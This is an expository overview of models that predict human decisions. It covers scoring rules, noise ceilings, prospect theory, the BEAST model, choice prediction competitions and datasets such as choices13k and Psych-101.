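# Training human simulators to predict human decisions, and the data they need

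## What a human simulator predicts and how its errors are measured

A human simulator is a model that takes a description of a choice and returns the probability that people will pick each option. Psychologists and economists have long written such models by hand, as equations. Over the past decade researchers have also trained neural networks and, more recently, adapted language models to make these predictions. The trained models learn from records of what people chose, which take time and money to collect. Much of the research is therefore about how many records a simulator needs, and whether psychological theory, a pretrained language model or a better choice of questions can replace some of them.

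Suppose an experimenter offers 100 people a choice between $5 for certain and a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing, and 70 of them take the $5. Each answer gives one choice record, a labelled example that pairs what a person saw and read with what that person chose. A simulator reads the same description and returns a probability for each option, for example 0.7 for the $5 and 0.3 for the coin toss. These probabilities form its predictive distribution. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) describes the simulator as a function from choice problems to decisions or to probabilities over decisions. An algorithm fits the function's parameters to labelled examples, and the aim is low error on problems outside the training set.

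The output is a probability because people differ from one another and one person's choices vary from occasion to occasion (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019, *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*). In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024), 155 people chose between the same 47 pairs of gambles four times in one session. Two answers by the same person to the same question agreed only 80.7% of the time, roughly what one would see if everybody had a favourite in each pair and picked it 89% of the time. The experimenters repeated some blocks in exactly the same order to test whether the preceding questions were swaying people, but it made no difference.

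Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, distinguish two sources of noise in one person's choices. The person's taste for risk may drift from moment to moment (preference noise), or the person may slip when turning a preference into an answer (response noise). In their example, someone choosing between the $5 and the coin toss is typically mildly cautious, but their taste for risk fluctuates evenly in both directions. With some response noise added, this person picks the coin toss 53% of the time, because in the model a bold moment makes the toss look much better than the $5, while an equally cautious moment makes it look only slightly worse. The option a person picks most often can therefore differ from the one they usually prefer.

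Forecasts of human behaviour have several uses. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on ten million human choices. They suggest running a planned experiment on the simulator first, to find the design with the largest effect or to estimate how many participants it needs. They also used their model to test a theory, by looking for choices that the model predicted well but the theory got wrong. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) mentions two more uses, helping artificial agents coordinate with people and tuning economic systems.

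### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a predictive distribution is the negative log-likelihood. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the simulator gave to the option the person picked, averaged over all choices. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% for the $5 scores 0.357 nats for each of the 70 people who took the money and 1.204 for each of the 30 who tossed the coin, which averages to 0.61. An uninformed forecast of 50% scores 0.69. An overconfident forecast of 90% scores about 0.76, worse than the uninformed one, because it scores 2.30 nats for each of the 30 people who tossed the coin.

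Mean squared error uses proportions instead of single choices. It is the squared difference between the predicted and observed proportions, averaged over problems. Here the forecasts of 50% and 90% tie, because both miss the observed 70% by 20 points and score 0.2² = 0.04. The two scores can therefore rank the same forecasts differently, and the error rate, a third common score, gives yet another ranking.

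| Forecast for the $5, when 70% take it | Negative log-likelihood (nats) | Squared error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The error rate is the probability that the forecast assigned to options people did not pick. It is a bad score for a simulator because, as d'Eon and colleagues point out, a forecaster minimises it by assigning all the probability to the most common choice, even when that forecast is plainly wrong about the population.

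The last row shows the main weakness of the log score. A single choice to which the model gave zero probability makes the total infinite. Predictions from classical game theory often have this problem. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten experimental datasets and found that in 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) gave zero probability to an action that at least one participant chose. They could score the theory only after adding a small chance of random play.

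D'Eon and colleagues also object that the log score depends on the data as well as on the quality of the forecast. If the 70% forecast is applied to a new group in which 90 out of 100 people choose the $5, it is now off by 20 points, yet its score improves from 0.61 to 0.44 because the new group is more uniform. They recommend reporting results as squared error on proportions. However, their argument concerns small interpretable models, which can rarely match the true distribution. For flexible models such as neural networks, they require only that a score give the true distribution the best expected value, which the log score does.

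Raising e to the power of minus the average score gives a typical probability that the model assigned to the choice actually made. Binz and colleagues report an average of 0.44 for Centaur, which corresponds to 64%, and 0.58 for the same language model before fine-tuning, which corresponds to 56%. Scores from different tasks are hard to compare because a blind guess scores 0.69 nats with two options and 1.39 with four. Centaur's scores range from almost zero on a simple task of pressing or not pressing a key to 4.07 in an experiment on aversive learning. Some papers report the sum over all choices instead of the average. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), for example, reports a sum of 262,572. "Mean squared error" is also ambiguous, because some papers use it for the squared gap between the forecast and each single choice, coded as 0 or 1. That error never averages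 zero when people disagree.

### Sampling noise and the noise ceiling

The observed proportion is only an estimate of the true rate. If the true rate is p and n people each choose once, sampling noise gives the proportion who pick the $5 a variance of p(1−p)/n. With a true rate of 0.7 and 16 people, the variance is 0.21/16, or about 0.013, so the observed proportion is typically off by about 11 percentage points. Even a perfect model, which predicts exactly 0.7, will therefore have a mean squared error of about 0.013 on such data. With 100 people, the error would be 0.0021.

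A model's expected error is this noise plus the squared distance between its forecast and the truth. With 16 people per problem, a forecast that is off by 5 percentage points raises the expected error by only 0.0025, from 0.0131 to 0.0156, so it takes many problems to distinguish that forecast from a perfect one. This is one reason simulators need so much data. A set of 13,000 problems with 16 people on each requires about 208,000 pairings of a person with a problem, and 100 people on each would require 1.3 million.

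The first of those cases resembles choices13k, a real dataset collected by Bourgin and colleagues. It has 13,006 gambling problems and an average of 16 people per problem. Their best network reached a mean squared error of 0.0091, which is below the 0.013 floor for that case. This is possible because participants chose in blocks of five trials, so each proportion rests on about 80 choices. At a true rate of 0.7, the floor would be about 0.0026 if all 80 choices were independent, and 0.013 only if each participant repeated the same answer all five times. The real floor is somewhere between these values, and it is lower for problems on which nearly everyone agrees.

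Another way to measure a model's accuracy is to count how many people one must observe before their average predicts the next person better than the model does. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) call this the "equivalent number of observations" in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*. The winner of their 2018 competition to predict choices between gambles scored 23.7. In the running example, where each person chooses once, a forecast would predict about as well as the average of 24 people if it missed the true rate by some 9 percentage points.

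A dataset's noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach on it. (For an error score, where lower is better, it is a floor.) In the running example, the ceiling for the log score is 0.61 nats, which is the score of the true probabilities. In general, the log score's ceiling equals the entropy of the choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) notes that the ceiling is notoriously hard to estimate, especially when an experiment never repeats a question or offers many possible answers.

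When several people have answered the same question, researchers can predict each person's answer from the others' answers. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) had ten people judge each set of sentence pairs and predicted each person from the majority of the other nine. This leave-one-out accuracy is a lower bound on the ceiling, and including the person in the vote gives an upper bound. If seven of ten people take the $5, both bounds are 70%. If the split is five to five, removing any person puts their option in the minority, so the lower bound is zero, while the upper bound is 50% with ties settled by chance. The lower bound can therefore be far too low when the group is small. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) uses the leave-one-out calculation with about 30 people on each of 1,000 questions.

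Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, estimate the ceiling with a lookup table, which forecasts for each problem whatever people did on that problem in the training data. The method needs many observations of every distinct problem. They then place a model between a naive guess and the table:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

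In the running example, a forecast of 60% scores 0.632 nats, which covers about 74% of the distance from the coin flip to the ceiling. A model with a large error can still score well on this measure. A version of prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, had a mean squared error of 67.38 when predicting how much money people thought a lottery was worth, yet it was 95% complete. The best model tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

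A ceiling holds only for a given set of information. Suppose half the population takes the $5 on 95% of occasions and the other half on 45%. The average is still 70%, but a simulator that can tell which half a person belongs to can reach 0.44 nats instead of 0.61. Similarly, the model of Binz and colleagues substantially beat the estimated ceiling on choices13k and on an experiment where people chose between money now and money later. It had access to each person's earlier choices, which the standard ceiling calculation ignores. When it had to predict each response without seeing the earlier ones, it reached roughly half the estimated ceiling, no better than the specialised psychological models.

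### Three different targets

A simulator may be meant to predict the most common choice, the proportion of a population making each choice, or one person's next choice, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. A model that always predicts the most common option gives the same answer whether 51% or 99% of people choose it. This may be enough to guess which option will win, but it is little help to someone who needs to know how many people will accept an offer. Wright and Leyton-Brown reject accuracy as a score because they want to predict the whole distribution.

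Even a perfect forecast of choice rates can leave individual choices uncertain. A rate of 70% could mean that everyone sometimes takes the $5 and sometimes doesn't, or that 70% of people always take it and the rest never do. Only in the second case could you predict a person's next choice with certainty from their past ones. The competition that Plonsky and colleagues describe had one track for predicting choice rates on 60 new problems and another for predicting particular people's decisions on problems that others had already answered in the training data.

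### Held-out data

These scores are informative only on data the model did not train on, because a flexible model can fit the quirks of its training set. The choice of held-out data also matters. Wright and Leyton-Brown first split their data by single observations, so the same game could appear in both the training and test sets. They later held out whole games, which protects better against overfitting, although one person's choices in different games could still appear in both sets. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* holds out whole sessions.

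Testing on held-out participants measures how well a simulator predicts new people in experiments it has trained on. Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the remaining 10%. Testing on held-out experiments measures how well it predicts decisions in a new task. They tested Centaur on a game in which players learn about three options. Its training data included games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur's error was 0.42 nats, compared with 0.62 for the language model before fine-tuning. A psychological model using parameters from the most similar two-option game had an error of 0.98, close to the 1.10 expected from random guessing.

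A model's performance on new people is a surprisingly poor guide to its performance on new tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned language models of many sizes on the same choice records. On held-out participants, the eight models they compare most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537 nats (lower is better), a range so narrow that they suspect a ceiling. On eighteen held-out experiments, the same eight scored between 0.788 and 1.033. The two sets contain different tasks, so the higher scores do not by themselves prove worse prediction. However, the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 0.028 to 0.244, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. The scores on held-out participants alone would therefore have given a researcher piloting a new experiment almost no basis for choosing between the models.

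## Building a simulator from a psychological theory

The oldest way to build a simulator is to write a formula. A psychologist proposes how people value an option, adds a rule that turns those values into choice probabilities, fits a few unknown numbers to recorded choices, and tests the predictions on choices not used in the fitting. The result is called a cognitive model. We can illustrate this with a choice between tossing a coin to win or lose $100 and declining the bet, which leaves the person at $0.

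### Putting a value on each option

The simplest value is the average payoff, or expected value, which is zero for both options here. A model that used only this value would predict indifference, but most people decline the gamble. *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which only 22% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing 100.

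Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalised in 1944, replaces each payoff x with its utility u(x), a measure of how much the outcome matters to the person, and weights it by its probability p:

EU = Σ p · u(x)

If each extra dollar matters a little less than the last, a fair bet becomes unattractive, but at these stakes the effect is tiny. For someone with $10,000 whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, tossing the coin is as bad as paying 50 cents. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, argue that people's dislike of losses is far too strong for this effect to explain.

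Expected utility also fails to predict how some choices change when probabilities change. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them chose the 3,000. When both probabilities were divided by four, giving a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the gamble on 4,000. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first preference means u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four cannot reverse that inequality, so no utility function produces both majorities.

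Prospect theory changes both parts of the formula. It treats outcomes as gains and losses from the person's current position, and it replaces probabilities with decision weights. The 1992 version uses these functions:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The exponent α makes each further dollar count for less, and λ (loss aversion) magnifies losses. γ distorts probabilities so that small ones count for too much and large ones for too little. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. For γ, they were 0.61 with gains and 0.69 with losses.

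With these numbers, winning $100 has a value of 100^0.88, or 57.5, and losing $100 has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or −129.5. The 50% chance gets a weight of 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss. The toss is therefore worth 24.2 − 58.8, or about −35, while declining is worth 0.

When a gamble has several prizes, the 1992 version ranks them and weights each one by w(the chance of getting at least that much) minus w(the chance of getting more). The 1979 version weighted each probability separately, and without an extra rule it could favour a gamble that was plainly worse than the alternative.

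The 1992 estimates come from 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions on 64 problems. Tversky and Kahneman fitted each student separately and reported the median of each parameter. No single student may have had all the median values, and the formula with those values does not reproduce every median answer. For example, the students typically wanted a prize of $202 to accept a gamble with equal chances of winning the prize and losing $100, but the formula gives about $274.

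### Turning values into probabilities

If people always chose the option with the higher value, nobody would toss the coin. A choice rule allows for some variation. The most common is the softmax rule, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = exp(s·V_A) / (exp(s·V_A) + exp(s·V_B))

Here V is an option's value and s is the person's sensitivity to differences in value. With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each option. At zero sensitivity every option is equally likely, and as sensitivity grows the highest-valued option becomes almost certain to be chosen. If s is 0.05, the term for the toss is exp(−1.73), or 0.178, and the term for declining is exp(0), or 1. The predicted acceptance rate is 0.178/1.178, or about 15%.

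This prediction depends heavily on loss aversion and sensitivity:

| Loss aversion (λ) | Value of the toss | Acceptance at s = 0.01 | At s = 0.05 | At s = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| 1.5 | −15.0 | 46% | 32% | 18% |
| 2.25 | −34.6 | 41% | 15% | 3% |
| 3 | −54.2 | 37% | 6% | 0.4% |

The random element greatly improves accuracy. Plonsky and colleagues fitted prospect theory to 182 problems and tested it on 48 new ones. The version that always picked the higher-valued option had a mean squared error of 0.1406, which is a typical miss of about 37 percentage points. A version with noisy choices had an error of 0.0198, or about 14 percentage points.

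### Fitting the free parameters

The standard method for setting the unknown parameters is maximum likelihood, which finds the values that give the recorded choices the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest negative log-likelihood. Suppose 22 of 100 people accept the $100 toss, and only the sensitivity is unknown. A sensitivity of 0.02 predicts 33% acceptance and gives an average negative log-likelihood of 0.558 nats per choice. At 0.05 the average is 0.544, and at 0.10 it is 0.791. The best value is about 0.037, which predicts the observed 22% and gives an average of 0.527.

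Although it was fitted to a single number, the model also predicts acceptance rates well at other stakes. It predicts that 33% of people will accept a toss for 50, 46% a toss for 10 and 49% a toss for 1. Erev and colleagues list rates of 34%, 48% and 49% for the same amounts, ignoring differences in currency. They count the disappearance of loss aversion at low stakes as an anomaly that prospect theory does not capture. That is true of a version of the theory in which people always choose the option with the higher value, because it predicts that they will decline the toss at every stake. Lower stakes shrink the difference in value between the options, and under the softmax rule a smaller difference moves the predicted rate towards 50%.

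The same model fails on a much easier question. When Erev and colleagues offered people a choice between 2 for certain and 3 for certain, they took the 3 in 97% of choices. In prospect theory, the two amounts are worth 1.84 and 2.63. At a sensitivity of 0.037, this difference has almost no effect, so the model predicts that only 51% will take the larger amount. A sensitivity of about 4.4 would produce the observed 97%, but the model would then predict that almost nobody accepts the $100 toss.

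Fitting also requires the right mix of questions. A loss aversion of 1.5 with a sensitivity of 0.084 predicts 22% acceptance of the $100 toss, and so does a loss aversion of 3 with a sensitivity of 0.023. The two versions also make the same predictions for every other toss with equal stakes, so no amount of that data could tell them apart. A question without losses could, such as a choice between $50 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. The first version predicts that 64% of people will take the $50, and the second predicts 54%. With 100 people, the observed rate is typically off by about 5 points, so this question gives only modest evidence.

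Tversky and Kahneman faced a related problem. Leaving the shapes of the value and weighting functions open would have given them too many parameters to estimate for each student, so they assumed particular curves. A poor fit could then be due to the curves rather than the theory.

### Learning from feedback

Many choice records come from tasks in which people aren't told the odds and learn from results. *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, for example, describes a task in which a participant chooses between the same two options 100 times, and each option carries a reward on 25 of those trials.

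A simple learning model keeps a running value Q for each option and updates it after every outcome:

new Q = old Q + η × (reward − old Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the person got and what they expected. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error is added to the old value. Suppose η is 0.2 and an option starts at 0. If it pays 10, then 0, then 10, its value goes to 2, then 1.6, then 3.28. If the other option is still at 0 and the sensitivity is 0.5, the softmax rule gives an 84% chance of choosing the first option next.

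This model has only two parameters, which a researcher can fit by maximum likelihood, predicting each choice from the outcomes before it. A choice record for such a task must therefore include the person's whole history of choices and rewards, not just the wording of the current question.

Learning can also reverse the biases that prospect theory describes. Erev and colleagues offered people a choice between 1 for certain and a 5% chance of 20, which have the same expected value. With its 1992 parameters, prospect theory overweights the small probability and values the gamble at 1.84, so it predicts that most people will take the gamble. But people chose it 39% of the time before any feedback, and 29% of the time in the last five of 25 trials, once they had seen feedback on both options.

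The learning model explains the fall. With a learning rate of 0.2, one win lifts the gamble's value from 0 to 4, but seven misses in a row bring it back below 1. Since a win comes once in 20 trials on average, the gamble looks worse than the certain 1 most of the time.

### BEAST, a single model for descriptions and feedback

A researcher who wants to predict choices by people who have both read the odds and seen some results could use either theory, and the two may disagree. Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Ori Plonsky designed BEAST (Best Estimate And Sampling Tools) to cover both situations with one process. The model simulates a population of artificial decision-makers, or agents, and the share of them who choose an option is the predicted choice rate. An agent chooses A over B if

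(EV_A − EV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + error > 0

EV is the agent's best estimate of an option's expected value. When the description gives the odds, EV is the true expected value. When the odds of one option are unknown, the agent starts with a slightly pessimistic guess and corrects it after each result. Suppose the first option has a 10% chance of paying 10, and the second pays 10 or 0 with unknown odds. To estimate the second option's value, the agent averages the first option's expected value, which is 1, with the value the second would have if both its outcomes were equally likely, which is 5. The average is 3, and shifting it 5% of the way towards the worst outcome, 0, gives a starting estimate of 2.85. Each result then moves the estimate a twentieth of the way towards what the option paid, so a first result of 0 lowers it to 2.71. This is the prediction-error rule with a learning rate of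 1/20.

ST is the average of a small mental sample. The agent imagines between one and three pairs of outcomes, one outcome for each option, and generates each pair with one of four sampling tools:

- The unbiased tool draws from the stated odds, using the same level of luck for both options. Once there is feedback, it recalls the results of a random earlier trial instead. It favours the option that does better most of the time, which is also the one a person is less likely to regret immediately.
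- The uniform tool treats all possible outcomes as equally likely, so rare events get too much weight.
- The pessimistic tool imagines the worst outcome of each option. It applies only if a gain is possible and the two worst outcomes are not too similar. Otherwise it works like the uniform tool.
- The sign tool draws from the stated odds but registers only whether the outcome is a gain, a loss or zero.

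The error term is random noise with an average of zero. It disappears when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect, so BEAST correctly predicts that practically everyone will choose 3 over 2.

At the start, an agent uses one of the three biased tools with probability β/(β + 1), and each of the three is equally likely. The probability falls as feedback accumulates. In an example from Erev and colleagues, the probability for an agent with a β of 3 drops from 75% to 60% after one trial with feedback and to 41% after 19. This decline shifts the model from overweighting rare events to underweighting them.

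For the $100 toss, the expected values are equal and the noise is too small to matter. An agent with a β of 1.3 who imagines a single pair of outcomes uses the pessimistic tool 19% of the time and then always declines. The other three tools are as likely to favour the toss as to reject it, so the agent accepts about 41% of the time. The average over the whole simulated population is about the same. BEAST makes the same prediction for a toss of 50, which people accepted only 34% of the time. It predicts this type of bet less accurately than the prospect-theory model fitted above, but it can handle a wider range of problems.

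BEAST has six free parameters, each of which sets the upper limit of one trait, such as noise or bias. Every agent gets a random value for each trait between the minimum and that limit. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes an implementation with 4,000 agents. Because the predictions come from simulation, no simple formula gives the likelihood of a choice. Erev, Ert and Plonsky instead fitted the parameters by trying a grid of values and keeping the set with the lowest mean squared error among those that also reproduced 14 known anomalies.

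*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan, 2026) says that prospect theory assumes people believe the stated odds and judge each option by itself, whereas BEAST assumes they doubt the description and fall back on strategies that worked in situations that seemed similar. However, BEAST contains no record of those earlier situations, only the four tools that are supposed to result from them. Accurate forecasts are therefore better evidence for the tools than for this explanation of their origin.

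### The choice prediction competitions

Researchers can always adjust a theory to fit results they have already seen. To prevent this, the team that built BEAST published it in January 2015 and challenged others to beat it at predicting the results of an experiment that had not yet taken place.

Competitors received 90 problems, each a choice between two gambles. The organisers had picked 30 to reproduce the 14 anomalies and generated the other 60 at random, so that a model could not succeed by handling the anomalies alone. The chosen problems went to 125 students and the random ones to another 161, who each answered half of them. Students answered each problem 25 times, the first five without feedback and the other 20 with it, which produced about 214,000 choices in total.

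The organisers ran the test experiment in April, with 160 students and 60 new random problems, and released the results only after the May deadline. They scored each model by its mean squared error over 300 choice rates, one for each problem in each block of five trials. Entries also had to reproduce the 14 anomalies. Twenty-five of the 53 registered teams submitted a model.

BEAST had an error of 0.0098, so it predicted the next person about as well as the average of 12 observed people did. The winner, a modified BEAST by Doron Cohen and Oded Cohen, reached 0.0089. The organisers also tested a noisy version of expected utility, which had an error of 0.0183. The 12 highest-ranked entries were all variants of BEAST, partly because the organisers had given everyone the model as a starting point. Only three entries were built on prospect theory. A reanalysis with resampled test problems found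 no significant difference between the winner and 12 of the other entries, so the competition was more helpful for identifying useful ingredients than for choosing one correct model.

Plonsky and colleagues organised a larger competition in 2018. Its training set had 210 problems, all 150 from 2015 plus 60 new ones. Another 60 stayed hidden for the test. Forty-six teams registered for the track on choice rates and 20 submitted models. The winner combined BEAST with machine learning, but an entry based on BEAST without machine learning came second and was not significantly worse.

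Plonsky and colleagues also compared the theories on described gambles without feedback, which prospect theory was designed for. On the 48 test problems of this type, BEAST had an error of 0.0100, about half that of the noisy version of prospect theory. They had fitted prospect theory only to problems of this type, while BEAST used the same parameters for these problems and for those with feedback or unknown odds.

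A larger comparison reached the opposite conclusion. He, Analytis and Bhatia (2022) tested 58 models on 19 datasets with more than 1,800 problems, and a version of prospect theory came first. They left out models without a convenient likelihood formula, such as BEAST. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) repeated the analysis with BEAST included. Prospect theory was still better on problems researchers had designed by hand, but BEAST matched or beat it when the problems were random and the predictions were for people not in the training data.

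The ranking therefore depends on where the test questions come from. Hand-designed problems often isolate the effects that prospect theory describes. A simulator that must predict unfamiliar people's answers to arbitrary questions faces a task closer to the randomly generated problems, although both competitions used only choices between gambles with numerical payoffs.

### What a theory saves and what it misses

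The main advantage of theory is that it leaves very few numbers to estimate. Tversky and Kahneman could fit a separate model to each of 25 students using that student's answers to only 64 problems. A network that starts with no assumptions about gambles would have to learn from the data that people prefer more money to less, that probabilities matter and that people dislike losses. Bourgin and colleagues describe building in such assumptions as a useful bias when data are scarce, because it reduces the risk of fitting noise.

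But counting parameters understates how much data went into a theory. Erev, Ert and Plonsky chose the sampling tools and the conditions for using them after studying the results of all 90 training problems, and they acknowledge adding some details after the fact to fit those results. Prospect theory likewise grew out of decades of experiments on where expected utility fails. A researcher who uses either theory benefits from that earlier data without collecting it again.

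That benefit rarely extends beyond one paradigm. Prospect theory does not describe how people learn from rewards, and the simple learning model cannot use stated odds. BEAST handles both, but its input is a list of payoffs and probabilities, so it cannot predict how someone will respond to a written dilemma or a job offer. Even a change from two options to three can make a model fail, as it did with the psychological model in the test of Centaur.

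Even within its paradigm, a theory cannot predict patterns it leaves out. One problem in the 2015 test offered a choice between 3 for certain and a gamble that paid between 2 and 6 with unknown odds. Before feedback, people chose the gamble 73% of the time, and BEAST's prediction for this problem was among its four least accurate. Cohen and Cohen's version of BEAST, which won the competition, added a preference for complicated gambles when the range of payoffs is narrow and an aversion to them when it is wide. More flexible fitting does not necessarily solve the problem. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes a study of a large set of gambles in which researchers used neural networks to find the best possible functions and parameters for the classic theories. Much of the variation in people's choices remained unexplained.

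## Collecting and formatting records of human choices

A simulator needs records of human choices to learn the patterns that a theory misses, and until recently few such records existed. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, report that influential papers on gambles used a few dozen problems and the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. Recruiting and paying participants is expensive, and Bourgin and colleagues add that psychologists rarely need one large dataset, because they build theories by isolating a few variables at a time over many small studies.

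### What a record must contain

At a minimum, a choice record needs the options and the person's answer. Most uses require more than that:

| Part of the record | What a simulator cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Distinguish a choice for real money from a hypothetical one |
| Every option on offer | Predict how the answer would change if the alternative were different |
| Feedback | Predict how people learn from results |
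| The person's earlier choices | Adjust its forecast to that person |
| The exact answer | Learn which mistakes people make, and not just how often they are wrong |
| Facts about the person | Predict how groups differ before seeing any of their choices |
| An anonymous identifier | Keep the same person out of both the training and the test data |

In tasks where people learn from results, the history of past choices and results makes up most of the record. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) write out such histories as text in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the published version of the Centaur paper. In an example from the paper's supplement, someone repeatedly chooses between four options labelled L, G, O and U. The first four presses try each option once and earn 84, 90, 53 and 24 points. The person then returns to G and gets 92. Without the scores, the record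 would not show why G was a sensible fifth choice.

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), participants read a short text along with a hint about what to look for, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. A simulator trained on both the text and the hint correctly predicted 71.0% of decisions about new texts, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.50 nats. Without the hint, accuracy fell to 60.8% and negative log-likelihood rose to 0.62 nats. A dataset with only the texts and answers would therefore have left out much of what people were responding to.

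The same choice can be stored as numbers or as words. In the choice prediction competitions, twelve numbers describe the two gambles and the block of trials, and the model predicts the proportion of people who chose a given gamble. This format is compact, but it doesn't record who chose what, and a different type of task would need a different set of numbers. A written transcript is much longer, but it can represent any task that can be described in words, so one model can train on many types of task at once.

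### Where records come from

Researchers can run a new experiment, pool studies that others have published, or use surveys and activity logs.

| Source | Cost | Control | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New paid experiment | Payment for every session | Researchers choose the options, instructions and feedback | Usually one task, in depth |
| Pooled published studies | No new participants to pay, but much conversion work | The original designs are fixed | Many tasks, with gaps between them |
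| Surveys | Low per answer, especially for existing polls | Good for the wording of questions | Broad topics and populations, but mostly opinions and intentions |
| Activity logs | Low per action for whoever owns the data | Little, because the site decides what people see | Real behaviour, usually on one site |

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares several existing datasets. SubPOP, a collection of opinion surveys, has 3,362 questions but reports answers by demographic group rather than by individual. It could help a simulator predict a group's answers, but it cannot show how one person's answers relate to each other. A set of online shopping logs records 230,965 actions by 3,526 people. Shoppers spend their own money, as participants do in few experiments, but shops often choose what to display based on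 what a customer did before. This makes it hard to tell from the log alone whether people bought an item because they preferred it or because the shop kept showing it to them.

### Buying new records: choices13k

An experiment avoids that problem because the researchers decide what everyone sees. To build choices13k, Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 pairs of gambles with the procedure from the 2015 competition and drew 13,006 of them at random. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant answered 20 problems, 16 with feedback and 4 without. They earned $0.75 plus 10% of their winnings from one problem chosen at random, which gave them a reason to take every problem seriously.

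The result was 242,879 judgments, with an average of 16 people per problem. (Dividing judgments by problems gives 18.7, probably because some problems ran both with and without feedback and the average counts the two versions separately.) At 20 judgments per session, that is roughly 12,000 sessions, so base pay would have been about $9,000. This estimate leaves out bonuses, Amazon's fees, staff time and any payments to people whose data the researchers discarded.

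They discarded participants who chose the gamble on the same side of the screen in more than 80% of trials. If the better-liked gamble is equally likely to appear on either side, an attentive person would be discarded by chance in at most about one in 400 sessions. The rule does not exclude people who click at random, and their choices pull every observed rate towards 50%. If one participant in ten clicked at random, a true rate of 90% would appear as 86%.

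The main design decision was how to divide the judgments among problems. With about 240,000 judgments, the options include:

| People per problem | Number of problems | Typical error in the observed rate when the true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60,000 | 23 points |
| 16 | 15,000 | 11 points |
| 100 | 2,400 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 240 | 1 point |

The errors are calculated on the assumption that each person contributes one independent choice. All four designs would cost the same $9,000 in base pay. The researchers would have needed about 65,000 sessions and $49,000 to get 100 people on each of the 13,006 problems instead.

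The 2018 competition took the opposite approach from choices13k, with fewer problems and more people on each. The full release, *All raw data for CPC18*, has 694,500 choices. Each participant answered a problem 25 times, so roughly 100 people answered each of the 270 problems. A newer dataset falls between the two. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analyses over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, or nearly 40 per game.

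It often makes sense to collect training data on many problems, with few people answering each. Sampling error is as likely to make a measured choice rate too high as too low, so a model trained on many similar gambles can average it out, but the model cannot do much about a type of gamble missing from the data. Peterson and colleagues also argue for broad coverage, because describing a pair of gambles can take dozens of numbers, so a few hundred problems leave most of the possible combinations untested.

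Tests are also more reliable when they include many problems. Bourgin and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 210 problems from choices13k and scored BEAST on each. Its error varied widely between these samples, but much less between samples of about 6,500 problems. When only a few people answer each problem, sampling noise still hides small differences between models, so one compromise is to collect a few answers on each of many training problems and more answers on each test problem.

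Bourgin and colleagues also used at most two blocks of trials per problem, compared with five in the competition. This cut the number of trials per problem by more than half without significantly changing their models' accuracy.

### Pooling published experiments: Psych-101 and Psych-201

A dataset like choices13k covers choices between gambles thoroughly, but it gives a simulator no examples of other kinds of decisions. Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur, combines 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, or about 178 per person. The tasks include slot machines with changing payoffs, memory tests and learning to sort objects into categories.

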